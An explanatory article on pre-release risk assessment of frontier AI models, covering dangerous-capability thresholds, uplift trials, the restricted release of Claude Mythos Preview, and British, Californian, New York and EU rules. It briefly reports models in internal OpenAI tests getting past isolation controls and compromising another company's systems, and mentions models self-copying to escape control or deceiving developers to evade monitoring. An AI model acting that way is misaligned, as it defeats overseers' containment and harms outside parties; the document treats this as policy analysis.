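# Concentration of dangerous AI capabilities in a few developers and the case for risk assessment before release

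## Frontier models, dangerous capabilities and how a release is assessed

A pre-deployment risk assessment is a structured judgement, made before a company releases an AI model, of what harm the model could cause and whether safeguards reduce that harm enough. It matters most for the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some of these models can help an attacker break into computer systems. Developers have also released models after failing to rule out that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers also worry about models escaping the control of the people running them. Since 2023, companies, governments and researchers have argued over whether an assessment should be a condition of release and who should run it.

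### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. This definition follows the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary agreement that 16 companies made at a government summit in South Korea. Because the definition is relative, which models qualify keeps changing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, none of which would qualify now.

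Anyone writing rules for frontier models has to decide how close to the state of the art a model must be to count as one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on developers, sets the limit at one year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). This limit excludes a specialised model that scores badly on general tests but is very good at, say, designing toxins. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) deliberately excluded such narrow models because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better.

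Legislators have preferred measurable definitions. California's SB 53 (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it counts as a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. One is to publish a safety framework, a policy that describes which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do when a model has them.

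### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could contribute to severe harm. In cybersecurity, an example is finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and writing the code to exploit it. In biology, it could be guiding a person without specialist training through the production of a known pathogen. A model could also escape its developer's control by copying itself to outside servers and earning the money to keep running there. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities, including deception and long-range planning, and expected the worst scenarios to combine several.

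People who agree that "catastrophic" risks need assessing may have quite different events in mind. Shevlane and colleagues meant tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California sets its threshold hundreds of times lower, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

To count as dangerous, an ability also has to add something to what people can already do. If instructions for a weapon are easy to find, a model that repeats them changes little, and Anderljung and colleagues would not call that ability dangerous. Uplift is the usual word for how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm beyond what they could do without it.

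What a model can do differs from what it tends to do. Misuse requires only the ability, since the user supplies the intention. Loss of control also depends on the model's own tendencies, which a tester has to look for separately. As a cautious rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued aims its developer never intended.

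### Four kinds of deployment

"Release" covers several arrangements, and they expose the world to a model in very different degrees.

Internal deployment means that a company's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or run research, before or without any public release. The Californian statute does not count this as deployment, because its definition of "deploy" requires a third party. It separately requires large developers to send the state, every three months by default, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

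A company can also release a model only to chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let defenders use the model first.

Most people use frontier models over the internet, through a company's servers. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, stay with the developer, which can filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a restricted set of users. An assessment of either release therefore has to cover its safeguards and its users as well as the underlying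 model.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, and the developer cannot take it back. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) see fundamental limits to how thoroughly a developer can safeguard such a model. Errors in assessment are therefore most serious for open-weight models, because the developer cannot correct them after release.

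### An assessment, step by step

Companies and regulators divide the work of assessing a release in different ways, but the order is much the same everywhere. The steps are easiest to follow through one example, a person with basic scientific training who wants to produce a known pathogen.

Assessors begin with threat modelling, which means describing how harm could occur. They work out with specialists what an attacker would have to do, where such attempts usually fail and what a model could change. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, experts might conclude that hands-on laboratory skill is the bottleneck. In the EU, companies that follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must write such scenarios for every serious risk they identify.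 CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that four risks are always included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The assessors then test the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes three methods, which require quite different amounts of effort. The easiest is to compare the model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe enough, the assessors can stop there. If it does not, they can test the bottleneck directly by checking whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory procedures. The most demanding method simulates a large part of the threat. Novices attempt a stand-in for the dangerous sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and the difference between their success rates is the uplift.

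Small uplift trials give imprecise results. Suppose that 5 of 20 novices succeed at a task without the model and 10 of another 20 succeed with it. The measured uplift is 25 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 29 points either way, so the result is consistent with no uplift and with an uplift of 50 points. Testers must also distinguish inability from refusal, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it, and a user who gets around the refusal would then have the answer.

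The company then compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, the report of test results published with the model, Anthropic treated the model as able to help synthesize non-novel chemical or biological weapons, but concluded that it did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. A company may treat a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot show that the model hasn't. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so in 2025, adding safeguards when tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

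Once a model reaches a threshold, the assessment turns to its safeguards. Specialists called red teams try to get harmful answers past the model's training and filters by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. The company also has to protect the weights, since a thief who copies them can run the model without its filters. Bengio and colleagues found that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high. They add that a red team's failure to find a weakness does not establish that the risk is low.

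Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Assessors have to judge how likely harm still is and how bad it would be, and they usually express the result in words rather than numbers. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Many developers judge only marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises them for choosing different baselines. As a result, two companies can agree about what a model does but disagree about whether its risk is acceptable.

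The last step is the release decision, for which Anderljung and colleagues sketched four outcomes. A model with no severe risk needs no special restrictions. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer might limit transfers of the weights and monitor the model closely for, say, 12 months. If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer can verify customers' identities and block the dangerous uses. If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should withhold the model, guard it against theft and consider deleting it.

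Under the European Commission's code, a company that finds the risk unacceptable must add safeguards and go back to the first step. It must complete the whole process at least once before it puts a model on the European market, but the company itself judges what risk is acceptable. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release.

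### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The thresholds in laws and company policies measure three different things, and arguments about them often go wrong because people treat the three as interchangeable.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which rules apply. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Compute thresholds are practical because a company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and a data centre operator may be able to check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone, because a fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms become more efficient, and because training compute does not show how people will use the model.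 Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

A capability threshold is a level of a dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards or a halt become necessary. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and deploy them, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. This threshold is much more directly related to the harm than a count of operations is, and a company can test for it. But it leaves out how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that these depend partly on circumstances outside the model, such as who is trying to attack whom.

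A risk threshold limits risk directly, in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest, for example, limiting the percentage-point increase in the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage, though they don't specify the numbers. They argue that limiting risk directly is right in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision.

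One compromise is for a company to first choose how much risk it will tolerate, then model how a capability could lead to harm and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold the company tests against. The approach is sensible, but it does not remove the uncertainty, because an error in the model would make the threshold wrong without making it look less precise.

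### From research papers to company commitments

Most of this procedure is only a few years old. In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that tests for dangerous capabilities should inform decisions about training, deployment and security. They noted that safety rules for food, drugs, airliners and cars already rely on tools for assessing new products. Under their proposal, developers would run their own tests, outside researchers would get access to the models, and independent auditors would give an opinion on whether release was safe.

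Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulation was needed because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and capabilities spread quickly to others. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough and discussed licences for deployment, but warned that regulation can increase the power of established companies. They did not think the models of 2023 yet had capabilities as dangerous as those they feared. By June 2026, Anthropic said its own Mythos-class models presented "significant risks".

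At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to adopt measures that researchers had proposed. They agreed to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that governments, in a separate statement, listed help with chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight among the severe risks. The companies' commitments were voluntary, and each company was to define its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

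Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Going into 2026, most such efforts were still voluntary, although the EU and California had begun to write parts of them into law.

### Where people disagree

Some people want the law to require a body independent of the developer to assess each model before release. Others would let developers do the assessment but require them to disclose their findings. Another proposal is to give governments early access to new models, so that officials can test them and prepare defences before the public gets them. Some people think no release should have to wait for an assessment.

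The choice between these views depends largely on how fast dangerous capabilities spread beyond the leading developers, what tests can detect before release, whether release is the right time to assess a model that staff may already be using, who should set the thresholds, and who should audit the developers.

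## The case for requiring a risk assessment before release

Advocates of a legal requirement to assess models before release usually rely on five claims. First, nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its training ends. Second, once training ends, the developer knows far more about the model than the people it could harm. Third, those people would bear much of the damage. Fourth, a release gives many people access to the model at once, and open weights cannot be recalled. Fifth, few companies develop frontier models, so checking them would cover most of the new danger at low cost. Only the fifth claim is directly about concentration, but concentration also affects how much good an assessment can do.

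### The five premises

A developer can work out in advance how much computation a training run will use, but not which skills the model will end up with. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to cyber defenders in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to exploit software flaws. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack) twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. A regulator who had cleared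 Mythos Preview based on its training plan or its predecessor's results would have missed this increase in skill.

The developer's advantage in knowledge is partly unavoidable. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. The company instead published cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints that will later let outsiders confirm what had been found and when. Carlini and colleagues admit that this secrecy makes some of their claims hard to verify.

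Other omissions are harder for an outsider to judge. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, told the prime minister in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A reader of the public version can't tell whether Byrne is right to worry or the redactions are harmless, but an assessor bound to secrecy could read the full text.

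As with pollution, the harm from an AI model can fall on outsiders. The developer earns the revenue, but if someone uses the model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital pays for the theft. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it notes that the figure is hard to estimate. Models can also harm outsiders without an attacker. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a separate company. This happened before any release, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent it.

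Liability law could in principle make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. In Britain, however, the Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, and that these businesses are often less able to spot the risks. The committee was mostly concerned with discrimination and privacy. Catastrophes raise further difficulties, because a victim has to trace an attack back to a particular model and no company can pay out more than it owns. The case for requiring a risk assessment rests only on the premise that developers bear too little of the harm, since they do care about their reputations.

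Exploiting software used to require rare expertise, which limited how many people could do it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. A general release would have given everyone with an account the same help on the same day, while defenders still had to patch their systems one by one. Withdrawing the model later would not have removed the exploits people had already written with it, and a developer cannot withdraw open weights.

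The remaining claim is that checking a few companies is cheap. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before release, but only at the "true frontier", where capabilities may be new and governments' expertise and sensitive data are most useful. Microsoft develops models itself, so such a rule could one day cover its own products. The public money involved so far is small. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), compared the £80 million a year that Britain's AI Security Institute receives with annual worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, which is more than 25,000 times as much.

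### Which premises depend on concentration

The case for assessing models before release would hold even if 500 companies could train frontier models instead of a few. Capabilities would still be hard to predict, developers would know more about their models than anyone else, outsiders would bear much of the harm, and open weights would be impossible to recall. Governments already require evidence of safety for medicines and aircraft for broadly similar reasons, a comparison Metreweli also made.

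Requiring a risk assessment before release would be more expensive and less useful if many developers had dangerous capabilities. Regulators would have to run or check hundreds of assessments. More importantly, holding back one dangerous model would achieve little if users could get the same help from many others. When only one or two developers have a capability, restricting it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. This benefit is easy to overlook because the usual argument from concentration is about administrative convenience, but it means that the strength of the case depends on how long a leading developer stays ahead.

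### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. Let p be the chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, d the chance that testers find the capability if it is there, and m the share of the harm that a response averts, for example by restricting access while defenders patch their systems. Let L be the loss if nobody responds and C the cost of the assessment. Assessment pays when

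p × d × m × L > C.

The following numbers are invented. Take a 2% chance that the capability is present, a 50% chance that testers find it, a response that averts 80% of the harm, and a loss of $50 billion, a tenth of Anthropic's rough figure for a year of cybercrime. The expected benefit is

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $50 billion = $400 million.

Now suppose that another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model within months. Attackers get the capability anyway, and the response only helps to the extent that defenders have used the time. If they can still avert 30% of the loss, the benefit falls to

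0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $50 billion = $150 million.

Whether either figure justifies an assessment depends on C, most of which is probably the cost of delay. The AI Security Institute's £80 million covers all its work for a year, so testing a single model should cost much less. But if waiting for the assessment costs the developer and its customers $200 million, the assessment is worth doing in the first case and not in the second.

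C should also include the cost of false alarms. In this example, 98% of models are harmless. If testers wrongly flag 5% of those, and each false alarm costs $1 billion in delayed benefits, the expected cost of false alarms is 0.98 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $49 million per model assessed. Making the tests more sensitive raises d but will often raise this cost too.

The $400 million is the value of assessing the model. A law requiring assessment is worth less, because some developers would assess and restrict the model without being told to. If that happens in three cases out of four, the law adds only a quarter of the benefit, which is $100 million, or $37.5 million if the open-weight rival arrives quickly. This estimate treats all developers as equally dangerous. Those that would not assess voluntarily may well have the weakest safeguards, in which case the law adds more than a quarter of the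 benefit.

Nobody knows p or L to within a factor of ten, so the formula can't settle whether a release gate is worth the delay. If p were 0.2% instead of 2%, $400 million would become $40 million. The formula is more useful for showing what people disagree about. Someone who expects rivals to catch up within weeks can accept every other number and still conclude that the gate isn't worth it.

For cyberattacks, m depends on how fast maintainers fix flaws. Anthropic's rules give them up to 135 days after a flaw is reported before the company publishes the details. If anyone could download an equally capable model after three months, many of those flaws would still be unfixed. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a period in which defenders have an advantage that may not last.

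### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview shows what a developer can learn about a model before release and how it can respond. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, after using it for several weeks to search for unknown flaws in real software. The company reported finding thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

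The count of "thousands" relies partly on the model's own severity ratings. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of them. This is good evidence that the ratings are roughly right, though Carlini and colleagues say they cannot be certain that all the remaining flaws are serious.

Anthropic decided against a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The company expected similar models to become widely available soon. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later explained that the company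 had worried less about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to turn them into exploits and combine those into complete attacks.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended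 target.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. A regulator extrapolating the trend would have underestimated GPT-5.5 slightly and Mythos Preview by much more.

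Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which had been heavily audited and already scanned by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage here is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

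The outside evidence supports Anthropic's claims about exploit writing, which was its main reason for restricting Mythos Preview. It also shows how easily an assessment can go wrong, for example by testing an early version that lacks a capability the released model has. Several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and some used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. In the AI Security Institute's first published tests, the model failed to complete a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, but Epoch AI notes that the institute later reported 3 successes in 10 attempts for the version Anthropic gave to its partners.

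It is less clear how long the lead lasted. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in mid-May, five weeks after the announcement, that outside tests suggested a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as good at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI later put Mythos Preview well ahead, but its headline comparison was with the ordinary GPT-5.5. If Axios was right, the restriction gave defenders only weeks before a second company had the same capability. However, OpenAI's model was not open-weight, and two companies that both control access can still keep a capability from most attackers.

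Supporters and opponents of a legal requirement can both cite Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. Anthropic looked for a danger, found one and limited the model's release, though no law required it to. It also chose the tests, decided what the results meant and picked who would get the model. Another developer could find the same capability and sell it to everyone. A requirement would be aimed at that kind of developer, and this one case doesn't show how common they are. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects of this kind.

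### The British committee's ten gaps

Britain has a well-regarded public testing body but no law on frontier AI safety. On 18 November 2026 a cross-party committee of MPs, chaired by Byrne, called for that to change. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements:

1. no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable
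2. no legal power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and internal use before release
5. no evidence that a model is safe before its release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
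10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The demand for safety evidence before release is fifth on the list, but it would do little without several of the others. A developer can't show that a risk is acceptable until someone has defined "acceptable". Officials can't check the evidence without access to the model. If they find the evidence unconvincing, they need the power to stop the release. The AI Security Institute has none of these powers, because it is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The committee points out that this cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

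Requiring evidence of safety is also stricter than requiring tests, because a test that finds no danger does not prove a model safe. A law would have to specify whether a regulator could accept a reasonable set of negative results, which would make the duty manageable, or must insist on something closer to proof, which no developer could supply today.

The committee does not expect assessment to be enough. It also proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, but says each has limitations if pursued alone. It concedes that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish open weights.

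### Would a British law cost Britain access?

The government's position has moved back and forth. In September its AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced four principles, including that independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage risks effectively. Two days later Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. Metreweli then called for developers to give independent researchers access to models, including open-weight ones, before release.

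The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty the next day, 6 December. He argued that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He also said that forcing regulation on AI firms was not as easy as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

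The claim that Britain cannot regulate foreign developers is too strong. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as it does for other imports. The EU already does this for the most capable models on its market. The British government does not seem to have believed the claim in October either. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

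The worry about losing access is more serious. Britain is a smaller market than the EU or the United States, and a developer facing an expensive or unpredictable British test could launch elsewhere first. The delay would affect British businesses, which mostly rent frontier models from foreign companies. Constantin also relays a report that officials fear a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. That access is valuable, and companies can withdraw it because it is voluntary.

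Still, nobody in these reports names a developer that has threatened to leave. Microsoft wants mandatory government testing of frontier models, and OpenAI wants stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. Neither has promised to accept a separate British test, and Microsoft wants countries to align their testing, so a British law that duplicated American tests would be riskier than one that recognised them. Reynolds also failed to distinguish a law to slow AI development, which would give companies a strong reason to avoid Britain, from a duty to hand over test results they already have, which would give them only a weak one. Avoiding a law would not guarantee Britain access to models, because access also depends on the US government, whose export controls took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026.

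A better argument against acting alone is that a British assessment requirement would not keep a dangerous model away from people who want to attack Britain. If a developer releases the model everywhere else, an attacker abroad can use it against a British hospital even if its sale is banned in Britain. In the earlier calculation, m would be close to zero unless the British assessment changed the release worldwide or gave defenders an early warning. If the model's weights were open, even people in Britain could download it from a foreign server.

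The government's alternative is to seek common safeguards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. This faces a version of the same difficulty because Britain needs the United States and China to agree, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) observes. Until they do, the most useful part of the committee's programme that Britain could enact alone is a right to see models and safety evidence early. The institute could then warn hospitals, banks and software maintainers about a new capability even if Britain could not stop its release. Concentration makes a binding release gate much easier for the countries where the developers are based than for a country that buys their models.

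## The case for developer-run assessment with public disclosure

Many of the leading AI companies are headquartered in California, so the state could enforce a release gate far more easily than Britain could. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which leaves both the assessment and the release decision to the developer but requires it to publish its methods and a summary of its results, and to report serious incidents to the state.

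People who favour this arrangement argue that developers' staff know the most about the models. They also argue that the science of testing is young, so a legislature that picks the tests now may pick bad ones and be stuck with them. They can hold this view without believing that developers are especially trustworthy.

### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

The month he issued his veto, Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, how the state should govern AI. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. The report recommends policies that generate evidence for later decisions, because AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. It also warns that initial design choices can be hard to undo, using the early internet as an example.

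A law that requires a specific benchmark could become outdated as models improve. If a legislature had made one hacking benchmark the official measure of a model's cyber skills in 2024, and the best models of 2026 all scored near the maximum, officials could no longer use it to distinguish a model that is good at hacking from one that is much better. Replacing the benchmark would take another bill.

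In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. They argue that the solution is a law whose first purpose is to produce the missing evidence.

The Carnegie report calls such a law "trust but verify", a phrase taken from the California Report. Developers would design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies would check their claims. The California Report also called for legal protection for outside evaluators who test models, safe ways for employees to report dangers, and a system for reporting harm after release, since even perfect safety policies would not prevent every accident. Singer was a lead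 writer of both reports and Cuéllar contributed to both, so the Carnegie report is partly a defence of the approach by people who designed it.

### What California requires before a release

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages risks from internal use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

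The statute lists in detail the subjects a framework must cover but leaves the decisions about them to the developer. For example, a framework must explain how the developer defines a dangerous level of capability, but the state doesn't set that level. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* includes independent assessments among a framework's required contents, but the enacted text only requires the developer to describe its approach to using third parties. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

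The company also publishes a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

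The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer can publish it when it releases the model, leaving outsiders no time to read it beforehand. Nothing in the statute requires the state to approve the report or lets the state delay the release.

### What it requires afterwards

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

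The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only category that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

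These incident reports are not public. The statute exempts them from California's public records law, and the office will instead publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in January 2027. The public learns about methods and test results directly from the company, but must rely on officials or voluntary disclosure to learn what went wrong.

Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents have some legal protection. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and a large developer must give them a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. These protections could matter a good deal, because an employee may know that a published summary is misleading long before outsiders could find out.

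A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, or departs from that framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Even the smallest developer that counts as large takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum penalty for one violation.

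### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it substantially, and signed the amendment in March 2026. Like California's law, the final version requires developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to report incidents. Neither law requires approval before release.

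*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, contrasts the act's 72-hour deadline for incident reports with California's 15 days. The difference may be smaller in practice. New York's 72 hours run from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), while California's 15 days run from discovery. A company that investigated for three weeks before determining that an incident had occurred could therefore meet New York's deadline and miss California's.

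The more important difference is that New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and evaluate large developers, who will pay for the oversight. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives and reviews reports. If the first frameworks are vague, New York's office could demand more detail without a new statute.

New York made other concessions to pass the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the law.

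### The European Union adds powers to act

The EU's AI Act also leaves the first assessment to the company. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and mitigate the risks it could pose. The provider must also secure the model and report serious incidents without undue delay.

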